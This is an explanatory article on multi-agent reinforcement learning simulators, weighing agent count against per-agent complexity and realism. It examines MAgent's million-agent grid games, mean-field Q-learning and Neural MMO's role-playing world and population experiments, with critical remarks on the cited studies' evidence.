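# Simulation platforms for multi-agent reinforcement learning: agent count, per-agent complexity and game realism

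## What a multi-agent simulator computes, and what it costs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. Each agent observes part of that world, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agents' behaviour so that they collect more reward. The agents may represent players in a game, robots in a warehouse or soldiers in an army. Researchers do most of the work in simulation because learning takes many trials and most of the early ones go badly. Many of the simulated worlds come from games.

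An *environment* is a simulated world with its own rules, observations, actions and rewards. A *platform* is software for building or configuring many different environments. Jin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications*, complain that earlier surveys focused on algorithms and neglected environments, even though an environment limits what agents can learn in it. Suarez (2024), in *Neural MMO*, a doctoral thesis on the role-playing environment of that name, gives the example of Atari games. Researchers can't use them to test whether an algorithm can learn theory of mind (a grasp of what others know and want), because no Atari game requires it.

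Multi-agent environments differ mainly in three properties. *Agent count* is the number of separately acting agents that share one running world. *Per-agent complexity* is how much one agent has to handle: the size of its observations and action set, the number of game systems such as combat or trade, and the length of play. *Game realism* is how closely the world's images, physics or rules resemble those of a game people play or physical reality. No environment offers high levels of all three with little computation. Suarez claims that Neural MMO combines large populations, high per-agent complexity and efficient simulation, and knew of no other project that did, but this claim does not cover lifelike images or physics. The trade-off arises mostly from the computation needed for each step.

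### One environment step

In an *environment step*, the simulator updates the whole world once, and every agent may act once. Level-Based Foraging, one of the environments in the overview *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, is a small example. It has agents and items on a grid, for instance two agents and three items on 8 × 8 squares. Every agent and every item has a level. An agent next to an item can try to load it, but succeeds only if the levels of all the agents loading that item add up to at least the item's level.

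The simulator first builds an observation for each agent. In the default version, each agent observes the whole grid. In a harder version, each agent observes only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. This restriction to part of the world's state is called *partial observability*. The observations here are short lists of numbers for positions and levels, whereas in a first-person game they are images with thousands of pixel values each.

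Next, the simulator or the attached training program runs each agent's *policy*. This is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the agent's observations into an action. In Level-Based Foraging, the policy picks one of four moves or an attempt to load. In other environments, it may have to make several choices at once, such as a direction to walk and an enemy to attack, or output continuous values such as an acceleration.

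Then the simulator resolves the actions. It cannot always do so one agent at a time, because to decide whether an item moves, it has to check which other agents are loading it. Other environments need rules for when two agents try to enter the same square or an agent attempts something impossible. Neural MMO, for example, ignores a move into solid stone. Next, the simulator updates the rest of the world. In Level-Based Foraging this involves little beyond removing the item, but richer worlds also change in ways no learning agent caused. In the first version of Neural MMO, each exhausted forest square had a 2.5 percent chance of regrowing its food at each step, and a physics simulator has to advance every moving body.

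The simulator computes the rewards last, and in the example they equal the level of the item collected. How the simulator distributes rewards determines the type of task. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* calls a task cooperative if all agents receive the same reward at every step, and competitive if one agent's gain is another's loss. In other tasks, agents have compatible goals but separate rewards, as in a simulated warehouse that rewards each robot for its own deliveries.

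The cycle repeats until the episode ends. The *horizon* is the number of decisions, or the playing time, in one episode. An *agent-step* is one observation and one action by one agent, so a world of 100 agents yields 100 agent-steps per environment step. *Throughput* is the number of steps simulated per second on stated hardware, and is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts environment steps or agent-steps. When many copies of a world run side by side, the agent count is the number of agents in one world, since agents in different worlds never meet. The experiments in OpenAI's *Neural MMO*, the 2019 announcement of that environment, used up to 128 agents in each of 100 worlds, so their maximum agent count is 128, not 12,800.

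### From steps to learned behaviour

The learning algorithm tries to increase the return, a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the first Neural MMO experiments, Suarez set the discount factor γ to 0.99 and gave agents a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive. An agent that never died would have a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Discounting is also one reason long horizons are hard, because a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004 percent.

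When several agents learn, giving each its own network would match human players, but Suarez points out that the experience needed then grows with the number of networks. The usual remedy is *parameter sharing*, in which many agents act separately using the same neural network. They can still behave differently because the network receives each agent's own observation. Suarez at first let groups of up to 16 agents share a network. In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) later trained a single set of weights on the experience of every agent in the world.

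Under *centralised training with decentralised execution*, training may use information about the whole world, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. Jin and colleagues list two alternatives, decentralising both stages or centralising both. If a single controller decides for every agent, the number of joint actions it must choose from grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million.

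In competitive tasks, *self-play* provides opponents by training agents against current or earlier copies of themselves. As the copies improve, every agent's task gets harder, which can produce an *autocurriculum*, a sequence of increasingly hard tasks that competing agents create for one another. Improving opponents also make scores hard to interpret. Suarez and colleagues warn that the average lifetime in a survival game can fall while the agents are getting better, because everyone has learned to fight. Agents that train on one map may learn that map and little else, so the simulator uses *procedural generation*, the creation of maps or scenarios by algorithm, to keep giving them new ones.

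### The cost of a step

Let W be the time for the world update, N the agent count, o the time to build one observation, p the time for one policy call, and I(N) the time that interactions between agents take. Then, roughly,

time per environment step = W + N × (o + p) + I(N)

total cost = time per environment step × environment steps needed to learn

This does not account for some of these computations running in parallel. It also has no separate term for updating the network, but that work grows with the number of agent-steps and can be included in p.

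Doubling the number of agents doubles N × (o + p) and may more than double I(N). If the simulator compares every agent with every other, 128 agents make 8,128 pairs and 1,024 agents make 523,776, so eight times as many agents need about 64 times as many comparisons. A million agents would make about 500 billion pairs. If each agent instead interacts only with what lies within a fixed distance, and the crowd does not get denser, the work per agent stays the same and I(N) grows only in proportion to N. For example, an agent in Neural MMO observes a square of 15 × 15 tiles, whether the map holds a hundred agents or a thousand.

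The agents share the world update, so the computation per agent-step is W/N + o + p + I(N)/N, and the first term shrinks as N grows. With parameter sharing, every agent-step is training data for the same network, so adding agents can reduce the computation needed for each step of experience. The value of that experience is less clear, because neighbouring agents observe much the same thing at the same moment. The saving also requires all the agents to run in one program. In Malmo, a platform based on Minecraft, each agent needs its own running copy of the game, so W grows with N as well.

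Per-agent complexity raises o and p, and Neural MMO shows that either can easily become too large. Before Suarez and colleagues changed how it stored data, gathering observations from nested Python objects made the entire environment run 50 to 100 times slower. For the policy, Suarez tried attention, a network mechanism that compares every observed entity with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. For 225 tiles, that is 50,625 comparisons for one agent at one step. Attention over so many tiles proved hard to train, and Suarez used a convolutional layer for the terrain, which needs less computation.

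How much computation realism adds depends on which part of the simulation is realistic. Lifelike images raise o, because the simulator has to render them, and p, because the network has to process pixels. Lifelike physics raises W, and also I(N) if agents can collide. A faithful copy of a commercial game may raise all of these, as well as the number of steps agents need to learn, because there is more to discover.

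That last number multiplies everything else. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, which presents a framework for fast simulators, puts the experience needed for complex tasks at millions to billions of steps. Long horizons and rare rewards increase the number. It also depends on the learning algorithm, and nobody can work it out beforehand from an environment's specification. In a world of 128 living agents, a billion agent-steps take fewer than eight million environment steps.

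Policy calls and learning can take more time than simulation. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) reports about 3,000 agent-steps per second on one processor core for its new engine, and 800 to 1,000 for the previous one. At the older rate, 32 cores would simulate a billion agent-steps in nine to eleven hours. Yet in 2021 Suarez and colleagues needed a few days to train on a billion observations with 32 cores and a graphics card. The comparison is loose because the older rate may not fit the 2021 version exactly, but it suggests that policy calls and learning took longer than the game did. Part of the delay came from the training software, which left the graphics card idle while the cores gathered experience.

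### Experience per second

Throughput is hard to compare across games, because one step may cover a twentieth of a second in one game and most of a second in another. Suarez and colleagues offer a measure that corrects for this, the real-time experience per second:

experience per second = agent observations ÷ (simulation time × real-time frame rate × cores used)

The agent count includes only independently controlled agents, not scripted characters. The real-time frame rate is the number of steps per second when the game runs at the speed intended for human players.

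One core of Neural MMO 2.0 runs at 3,000 agent-steps per second. Each step represents 0.6 seconds of game time, so the real-time frame rate is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67 steps per second. The measure is therefore 3,000 ÷ (1 × 1.67 × 1) = 1,800, meaning that a single core produces 1,800 seconds, or half an hour, of one agent's experience every second. With 128 agents in the world, the core runs the game at about 14 times real time.

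The result depends on the length of a tick, which the sources agree is 0.6 seconds. Suarez and colleagues equate a billion observations with just over 19 years of play, or about 600 million seconds, which gives 0.6 seconds per observation. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez and Isola (2020) describe lives of more than 10,000 steps as lasting over an hour and a half in real time, and at 0.6 seconds a step, 10,000 steps last 100 minutes. The 2023 paper states the 0.6 seconds directly. It also claims a speed of 5,000 times real time per agent, but the correct figure is 1,800, because 3,000 should be multiplied by 0.6, not divided by it.

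The measure favours slow games. A game with 20 steps per second and the same 3,000 agent-steps would score 150, although the computer works just as hard. Whether the slower game deserves a score twelve times as high depends on how much an agent learns from one decision. The formula does not account for this or for graphics processors. Suárez and colleagues measured the 3,000 with agents that acted at random and could not die, because dead agents take no computing time and would have inflated the figure. Random actions need no neural network, so the result does not include p. The speed also depends heavily on what the agents do, and trained agents behave differently from random ones.

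### Four kinds of complexity

An environment can be realistic in one respect and crude in another. In *Unity*, Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018) distinguish four axes of complexity. Sensory complexity is the richness of an agent's observations, especially images. Physical complexity concerns how bodies move and how finely an agent can manipulate its surroundings, and it matters most to researchers who want to transfer a policy to a real robot. Task-logic complexity is the difficulty of the problem itself. Their example is Go, which has almost no visuals or physics but has a vast number of possible continuations and positions that are hard to evaluate. Social complexity comes from other agents, through communication, cooperation and competition within and between groups.

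The axes match the terms of the compute formula fairly well. Sensory complexity affects o and p, physical complexity affects W, and social complexity affects N and I(N). Task logic is the exception, since it may take almost no compute to simulate. A computer can apply the rules of Go very quickly, but an agent needs so many games to learn to play well that training still takes a lot of compute.

Juliani and colleagues apply the scheme to the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of old Atari games. They credit it with visual input from pixels, hierarchical problems in a few games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a speed of thousands of frames per second. They also find its visuals relatively simple and its physics unrealistic, and it allows only one agent. These limitations presumably account for much of its speed.

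The first two of the four axes cover realism in images and physics, while fidelity to a real game's rules belongs mainly to task logic. Social complexity requires more than one agent, but a high agent count does not guarantee it. A hundred agents that can trade, fight and form teams can interact in more ways than a million that can only move and attack. Juliani and colleagues, who work for the company behind the Unity game engine, argue that modern game engines can supply all four kinds of complexity. Their argument concerns what an engine can represent, and the resulting simulation may still take a lot of computation to run.

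### A first map of the environments

In 2021, Suarez and colleagues compared Neural MMO with other well-known environments. The main rows of their comparison follow, from most agents to fewest.

| Environment | Agents (maximum) | Horizon in minutes | Task | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAgent (simple agents on a grid) | 1,000,000 | 1 | Open-ended | High |
| Neural MMO, large maps | 1,024 | 85 | Open-ended | High |
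| Neural MMO, small maps | 256 | 10 | Open-ended | High |
| Dota 2 (commercial team battle game) | 5 against 5 | 45 | Fixed | Low |
| Hide and Seek (physics simulation) | 3 against 3 | 1 | Flexible | Low |
| Capture the Flag (first-person game) | 3 against 3 | 5 | Fixed | Low |
| Pommerman (small board game) | 2 against 2 | 1 | Fixed | High |
| StarCraft II (commercial strategy game) | 1 against 1 | 20 | Fixed | Low |
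| MineRL (Minecraft) | 1 | 15 | Flexible | Low |
| NetHack (text-based dungeon game) | 1 | "Long!" | Flexible | High |

Suarez and colleagues, who built Neural MMO, drew up this table, and it favours the qualities they were building for. It has no column for images or physics, where Neural MMO would do badly. The efficiency column is a qualitative judgement, not based on measurements, and it is coarse. It rates MAgent, NetHack and Neural MMO all "High", although Suarez and colleagues write that the first two are more computationally efficient than Neural MMO.

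Even so, the ratings are consistent with the cost formula. The five environments with low ratings all have ten agents or fewer, so population size cannot be the cause. Each uses a commercial game, a physics engine or a three-dimensional first-person view, which makes updating the world or generating observations computationally demanding. The three environments with hundreds of agents or more are all simple grids.

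The horizon column is in minutes, which need converting to decisions before the rows can be compared, because agents act at different rates. The 85-minute horizon on Neural MMO's large maps corresponds to 8,192 decisions, but an agent that acts 20 times a second makes that many in under seven minutes. The StarCraft row describes the full two-player game, in which each player commands an entire army. Researchers who study cooperation mostly use a smaller version in which each unit is a separate agent.

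## MAgent: up to a million simple agents on a grid

MAgent can hold more agents than any other environment in the table above because each agent needs little computation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and University College London released it in 2017 for experiments with hundreds to millions of agents. In *MAgent*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2018) give a limit of one million agents on a single GPU server. MAgent is a platform in which users can configure their own games, but most of the work below uses its ready-made ones.

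### A small world for each agent

MAgent's world is a grid. Each agent has a rectangular body, health points and a view of the squares around it. It can move, turn or attack. A C++ engine updates the grid, and researchers set the rules in Python. They can define several types of agent with different sizes, speeds, views and attack strengths.

The Farama Foundation's *Battle* page, which documents the current version, gives the default settings of the best-known game. Two teams of 81 agents meet on a map of 45 × 45 squares. Each agent observes the 13 × 13 squares around it. It receives five numbers per square, 845 in all, which show whether the square holds an obstacle, a teammate or an opponent, and the health of any teammate or opponent there. The agent has 21 possible actions: do nothing, move to one of 12 nearby squares or attack one of the 8 adjacent ones. An optional setting adds turning.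 An agent has 10 health points, loses 2 with each hit and regains 0.1 per step. The game lasts at most 1,000 steps.

These rules keep every term of the computation formula small, because little happens in the world apart from what agents do, and agents see and interact only locally. Even so, the observations of a million agents with this view would contain 845 million numbers per step, or about 3.4 gigabytes at four bytes each.

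MAgent relies on agents of the same type sharing parameters. Two agents with the same observation would then always favour the same action, so Zheng and colleagues also train an *embedding* for each agent, a short list of numbers that represents its identity and serves as an extra input. The deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each possible action, was the most successful of the three learning algorithms they implemented. Training agents on one of the example games takes about a day on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, according to the original code page, geek-ai's *MAgent*.

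### Reward rules and three games

A reward rule in MAgent is a logical expression over events. An event has a subject, a predicate such as "attack", "kill" or "collide", and usually an object. Users combine events with *and*, *or* and *not*, and when the expression is true, the engine pays the stated rewards to the agents involved. MAgent's *get started* guide has an example with tigers and deer, which amounts to this:

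(tiger A attacks deer C) and (tiger B attacks deer C) → A receives 1, B receives 1

A and B can be any two tigers. A tiger that attacks alone gets no reward from this rule, so the designer has made cooperation necessary without specifying how the tigers should cooperate.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated three games in MAgent. In *pursuit*, a predator gains 1 when it attacks a prey, and the prey loses 1. Predators get no separate reward for teamwork, but they learned to close in around a prey together so that they could attack it at every step. In *gathering*, agents can eat food or kill one another to have the food to themselves. They learned to rush for the food at first and to fight when they came close to each other. In *battle*, armies of hundreds learned through self-play to encircle opponents and to use what Zheng and colleagues call guerrilla warfare.

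The evidence for these behaviours is limited. The paper is a two-page description of a demonstration, with pictures but no count of how often each behaviour occurred. Zheng and colleagues also hope MAgent will help researchers study emerging languages, leadership and altruism, but they report none of these, and their agents have no action for sending messages.

The rewards in battle don't encourage altruism either. In the default settings, an agent earns 5 for a kill and 0.2 for hitting an opponent, and loses 0.1 for each attack, 0.1 for dying and 0.005 per step. An agent that dies while making a kill therefore gains far more than it loses, and agents earn nothing for protecting teammates. According to the Farama documentation, these individual rewards make coordination difficult.

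### The million-agent predator-prey study

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), several of whom also worked on MAgent, tried to show a use for very large populations. In *An Empirical Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, they studied whether learning agents would follow the population patterns known from biology. Their code, *1m agents*, is separate from MAgent but has a similar grid world.

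Predators, prey and obstacles start at random positions, and only the predators learn. A predator starts with a health of 1.0 and loses 0.01 per step, so it starves after 100 steps if it never eats. It can eat any amount and store the food as health. Both species can breed.

Predators can hunt in groups. A group can capture a prey only if enough of its members are inside a square area around the prey. If several groups meet this condition, the largest takes the prey and its members share it equally. Larger groups therefore win prey more often, but each member gets a smaller share. Besides moving, turning and standing still, a predator can join a random group within its view or leave its current one.

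All predators share a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It receives each predator's local view and a list of five numbers that identifies the individual. Learning repeats four operations at every step:

1. Each predator takes the action with the highest estimated return or, with probability 0.1, a random one.
2. Each predator adds its observation, action, reward and next observation to a shared buffer.
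3. The algorithm updates the network on all these experiences together.
4. It empties the buffer.

The update is the standard one for Q-learning, where Q(s, a) is the estimated return from action a in situation s, and α is the learning rate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The estimate moves towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. A normal DQN stores old experiences and trains on random samples of them, because one agent's consecutive experiences are too similar. Yang and colleagues argue that a huge population provides enough variety within a single step. Old experiences could also distort the network's estimates, because the other agents have changed since then.

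In the first experiment, 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey started on a map of 1,000 × 1,000 squares. Their numbers rose and fell in cycles. As the predators learned to hunt, the prey declined, the predators then starved, and the prey recovered. Yang and colleagues compared this with the Lotka-Volterra model, a pair of equations from population biology:

dp/dt = p (α − βq)

dq/dt = q (δp − γ)

Here p is the number of prey and q the number of predators. The symbol α now means the birth rate of the prey, and γ now means the death rate of the predators. The symbol β describes how hunting reduces the prey, and δ describes how it feeds the predators.

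One fitted value, α, supports the comparison. It was 0.0067 in the run where the researchers set the prey's birth rate to 0.006, and 0.0086 in the run where they set it to 0.01. The death rate fits less well. At the fitted 0.001 per step, a predator population without prey would take about 700 steps to fall by half, but a predator with no stored food dies within 100. The fitted values also put the balance point at about 18,000 predators and 1,600 prey in the first run, and 24,000 predators and 1,300 prey in the second, whereas prey far outnumber predators among lynx and hares, the natural example that Yang and colleagues cite.

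The paper does not measure how closely the curves fit, and its text does not state how long any run lasted. From the fitted values, one small cycle would take 2,000 to 2,400 steps. In the model, predators lag behind prey by a quarter of a cycle, but Yang and colleagues mistakenly describe one population as peaking when the other is at its trough, which would be a lag of half a cycle. The match with biology is a resemblance in shape, based on two runs, the second of which reused predators from the first.

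Yang and colleagues then tested whether the population cycles depended on learning. They trained predators at the lower birth rate, switched off learning and moved them to the world with the higher rate. The prey filled the map, and the predators, no longer able to form groups, starved. The researchers conclude that individual intelligence is essential to the cycles. But these predators faced conditions they had not trained for, and the study did not test them in their original world with learning switched off. The Lotka-Volterra equations also produce cycles without any learning.

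The largest population appears only in the second experiment, on grouping. The researchers made the predators immortal and kept their number fixed, at 10,000 in one run and two million in another, on a map of 10,000 × 10,000 squares. The prey were "sheep", which only a group could catch, and "rabbits", which a predator could catch alone. Whenever prey ran low, the researchers added the other kind. The share of predators in groups dropped to nearly zero right after rabbits arrived, rose a little as the rabbits disappeared, and jumped when sheep arrived. This is good evidence that the shared policy responded to the food supply. The drop was so quick that the network may already have learned a response to each kind of prey, and so had nothing to relearn when the prey changed. The pattern was much the same with 10,000 predators, so nothing in the experiment suggests that two million were needed.

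### Replacing the neighbours with their average

Agents that share a network still need a way to take each other's actions into account. Sixty-four agents with 21 actions each have more than 10⁸⁴ joint actions, far too many to learn a value for each. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) used an approach from physics, replacing an agent's neighbours with their average. According to the survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they were the first to combine mean-field theory with multi-agent reinforcement learning.

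They first assume that the value of agent j's action depends on its neighbours one pair at a time. Then they replace the pairs with a single average neighbour:

Qⱼ(s, a) = (1/Nⱼ) Σₖ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ) ≈ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ), where āⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) Σₖ aₖ

Here a stands for everyone's actions, aⱼ for the agent's own, aₖ for that of neighbour k, and Nⱼ for the number of neighbours. Each action is encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen action. In battle, the average āⱼ is a list of 21 numbers giving the share of neighbours taking each action, however many neighbours there are.

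The approximation works because each neighbour's action equals the average plus a deviation, and the deviations add up to zero, so the first-order error vanishes. The remaining error is small if Q changes smoothly, and tends to cancel out if the neighbours are alike. However, averaging removes the information about which neighbour took which action. If five of ten neighbours attack and five retreat, the average is the same whichever five attack.

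The average and the policies also depend on each other, so the algorithm chooses actions using the previous average and then computes a new one. Yang and colleagues prove that the learned values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The proof requires every intermediate game to meet a condition that they call strong, although training seemed to work without it.

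The mean-field method was tested on MAgent's battle game with 64 agents per side. Four algorithms trained through 2,000 rounds of self-play and then fought each other for another 2,000. Mean-field Q-learning clearly beat plain Q-learning, which ignores the other agents' actions. Mean-field averaging also helped actor-critic learning, which trains a separate policy network alongside the value estimates. But plain Q-learning did far better than the mean-field actor-critic, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the averaging. The ranking was the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256.

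Q-learning kept up to 500,000 items of old experience, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it benefited from learning from them in shuffled order. That fits poorly with the predator-prey study, which has the same first author and discarded old experience on principle. Neither paper tests the two approaches against each other.

Another experiment's design weakens its evidence that other methods fail in large populations, because the larger populations also had a much harder starting point. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 9, and the reward is highest when the total is near 445. All methods did well with 100 agents, but only the mean-field ones learned with 500 or 1,000. When agents pick at random, 100 of them already reach about 450, while 1,000 reach about 4,500, where the reward is practically zero and gives a learner almost nothing to go on.

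Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the method to populations with several types of agent. In *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021), each agent learns separately from its own estimate of the average, and this method beat both original mean-field algorithms in the battle game.

### MAgent2 and its users

The original MAgent is no longer maintained. Its successor is MAgent2, from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains reinforcement-learning software. Both versions have the MIT licence, so anyone may use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. The package page, Farama Foundation's *MAgent2*, lists version 0.3.4, from May 2026, with builds for Linux, macOS and Windows. The games now use PettingZoo, a common interface for multi-agent environments, so researchers can connect them to standard training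 software.

MAgent2 is still used, mostly to test algorithms on moderately large teams. *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests ways for agents to exchange messages, with 25 to 61 agents in pursuit and 20 to 64 in battle. *SCoUT* (2026) also studies communication, using battles with 20 to 100 agents per team against an already trained opponent. The game has no messaging, so both papers add it through the learning algorithm. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) combines the averaging idea with learning from recorded data. It is designed for thousands of agents, and its tests include battle.

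### How many agents, and how many learners

The million in MAgent's description is a capacity. The experiments used far fewer agents, apart from the one grouping run in the separate program:

| Experiment | Agents in one world |
|---|---|
| Predator-prey cycles | 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey at the start |
| Predator-prey grouping | 10,000 or 2,000,000 predators |
| Mean-field battle | 128 in the main test, up to 512 |
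| MAgent2 battle, default | 162 |
| *SCoUT* battle | 40 to 200 |

Many agents can share a single learner. Ray's *Multi-agent environments*, the documentation of a widely used training library, describes a function that assigns N agents to M policies, where M can be anything from one to N. In the predator-prey study, M was one, so the experience of all two million predators updated the same network. The identity numbers let individuals behave differently, but Yang and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect.

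If a million agents each had a separate network and split a billion agent-steps of experience equally, each network would have only a thousand to learn from. *Evolution Of Societies Via Reinforcement Learning* simulates 200,000 agents that learn separately, but they play classic two-player games such as rock-paper-scissors in random pairs and have no world to move around in.

Softmax's *Magent Battle*, an online league from 2026, uses a version of the default battle with 162 soldiers but only two competing policies. Each policy commands an army by giving orders to nine squads every 20 steps. A fixed program turns the orders into the soldiers' moves, so the game arguably has only two agents.

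Zheng and colleagues argue for simulating large numbers of agents by analogy with collective intelligence, in which a group solves problems that no member could solve alone. They point to stock trading and city transport as areas where many artificial agents already interact. At the time, other platforms could handle a few dozen agents at most, and Yang, Yu and colleagues add that findings at that scale may not carry over to whole populations. Some questions do require many agents, since a population curve means little with ten animals and an average represents an agent's neighbours poorly when there are only two.

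One objection is that adding more of these simple agents only repeats the same few interactions, whereas Neural MMO gives hundreds of agents more to do. That may not matter for patterns that arise from simple rules, such as crowding or predator-prey cycles, and simple agents make the causes of those patterns easier to find. But the results so far support using thousands of agents for such work, and nobody has yet used MAgent to show an effect that appears with a million agents but not with ten thousand.

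## Neural MMO: hundreds of agents in a role-playing game

Neural MMO has far fewer agents than MAgent, but each agent has more to do. Joseph Suarez began developing it in 2017 and published the first version in 2019. It is modelled on massively multiplayer online role-playing games (MMOs), in which many people share a persistent world, gather resources, fight and gradually strengthen their characters. Suarez presented it as a middle ground between complex environments and large populations. The 2021 version supports up to 1,024 agents, but most experiments have used 128 or fewer. The code is MIT-licensed, and users can change almost every number in the rules through a configuration file.

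### Food, combat, skills and equipment

The world is a grid of grass, forest, stone, water and lava. In the first version, as Suarez describes it, an agent starts with 32 units of food and 32 of water, and uses one of each per step. When either runs out, the agent loses one health point per step, or two if both do. It has 10 health points, so an agent that did nothing would die after about 37 steps.

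Water never runs out, but a forest square yields only 5 units of food and then takes 40 steps on average to regrow. An agent therefore needs about eight forest squares to feed itself indefinitely, which limits how many agents a map can support. An agent alone on the map survives easily, but with a hundred others it has to find food they have not already eaten.

Agents can also fight, using three kinds of attack. A melee attack reaches only adjacent squares but does 10 points of damage, enough to kill a healthy agent at once. A ranged attack does 2 points at up to two squares. A magic attack does 1 point at up to three squares and freezes the target for two steps, which gives the attacker time to escape or close in. Each point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker.

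*Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) added skills that improve with use. Gathering food raises an agent's Hunting level, which lets it collect and carry more. Fighting improves its accuracy, damage, defence and maximum health. The 2021 version added scripted characters, and an agent can win their armour by defeating them. Passive characters flee, neutral ones fight back and hostile ones hunt the agents. By version 2.0, in 2023, the game also had eight professions, 16 types of item in ten quality levels, and a market where any agent could trade with any other. The professions depend on one another, since agents need tools to gather resources and resources to make weapons.

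Users can switch these systems on and off separately. With only food and water enabled, the game tests foraging. Each additional system gives agents something else to weigh against finding food and water.

### Choosing a target from a changing list

Agents in Neural MMO aim an attack at a particular agent, whereas agents in MAgent aim at a square. The number of agents in view changes all the time, and an ordinary neural network cannot handle this directly because it has a fixed number of inputs and outputs.

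Each observation is a list of objects with attributes. Each of the 225 squares around the agent has a position and a material. Every agent on those squares has about a dozen attributes, including its health, food, water and position. Actions can take arguments. Moving takes a direction, and attacking takes a style and a target, which must be an agent in the current observation.

The 2021 network of Suarez and colleagues first turns each object into an embedding of 64 numbers. It combines the embeddings into a single summary and passes this to a layer with a memory of earlier steps. The output of that layer, h, represents the agent's situation. To choose a target, the network compares h with the embedding zₖ of each visible agent k:

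P(target k) = exp(h · zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(h · zⱼ)

The network passes h and zₖ through a few more layers, then takes their dot product, h · zₖ, as a score that is high when the two lists of numbers match well. The formula turns the scores into probabilities and works whether two agents are visible or fifty. Directions and attack styles also have learned embeddings, so the network selects them the same way.

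In the 2019 experiments, the game directed each attack at the agent with the lowest health, and the policy chose only the attack style and where to move.

### Three decisions that save computation

First, Neural MMO draws no images during training. Agents receive the game data that a renderer would use to draw the screen, and people can watch in a separate three-dimensional viewer. Suarez (2025), in *PufferLib 2.0*, a paper on a training library that now includes Neural MMO, estimates that this makes observations 1,000 times faster. But it also means Neural MMO cannot test whether agents can learn from images.

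Second, the environment keeps a copy of the game state in memory as a flat table of numbers. Python programs usually store a game as nested objects, such as a map that holds squares that hold agents that hold attributes. Collecting an observation then means following these links one by one, for every agent at every step. Neural MMO instead updates the table whenever something changes and builds each observation by selecting rows from it. Without this table, the environment ran 50 to 100 times slower.

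Third, the rules take little compute. Movement on a grid needs no physics engine, and commercial MMOs used similar techniques to support player populations the size of small cities on 1990s hardware. *RuneScape* and other popular MMOs run on grids and only smooth the animation, which Suarez and colleagues cite against the common belief that grid worlds are simplistic.

As a result, the game accounted for only 0.5 to 2 percent of processor use in the 2020 experiments. Almost all the rest presumably went to the neural networks and to moving data between machines.

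### Do larger populations produce better agents?

The best-known experiment on Neural MMO tests whether agents learn more in a crowd. In 2021, Suarez and colleagues switched off combat and equipment and trained agents for one day in each of three worlds, capped at 4, 32 and 256 living agents.

| Population cap in training | Mean lifetime (steps) | Exploration (squares from start) | Foraging skill level |
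|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 | 19.9 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 | 21.6 |

Agents from small populations foraged only near their starting points, while those from the largest population spread over the whole map. Suarez and colleagues attribute this to competition, which forces an agent to explore when others have eaten the nearby food.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate population size. All the agents in a world train the same network, so a full world of 256 produces 64 times as much experience per environment step as a world of four. Its steps take longer, which reduces the advantage over a whole day, but each update of the world still serves all the agents. The paper does not report how many agent-steps each network trained on, so the network from the largest population may have done better partly because it trained on more experience.

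The test conditions also favour agents that trained in a crowd. Suarez and colleagues raised the population cap when they tested agents from small populations, and attribute those agents' short lives to overcrowding and starvation. They do not state the new cap. Testing in a crowded world is reasonable, since four agents with a map to themselves would survive easily whatever their skill, but a fairer comparison would give every network the same number of agent-steps and then test each at all three population sizes.

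An earlier experiment avoids some of these problems. In 2019, Suarez trained populations capped at 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents, and gave every network the same number of agent lifetimes to learn from. He then put agents from two experiments into one world and compared how long they lived. Agents from the larger population lived longer at every population size he tested. This makes it less likely that extra practice or familiarity with crowds explains the whole effect.

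However, these worlds also had different numbers of separate networks, from one in the smallest to eight in the largest, so agents in the larger worlds met more opponents and more varied ones. Suarez varied the number of agents and the number of networks separately only when he studied exploration. On a single fixed map, agents covered more ground as their number grew, but on randomly generated maps, populations of every size explored adequately.

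Eight populations, each with its own network, settled in different regions of the map, whereas a single population tended to follow one path deep into it. Suarez suggests that agents cannot outcompete others that share their network, so each population looks for an area that can feed all its members. The evidence is maps of where agents went, with no measure of how far the populations separated.

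### Learning to fight from a reward for survival

In the 2021 experiments, which used small maps of 128 × 128 squares with all the game systems switched on, agents learned several skills from a reward of −1 for dying and nothing otherwise. They first learned to forage and explore, then to fight each other, and finally to pick out passive scripted characters, which don't fight back but provide combat experience and equipment.

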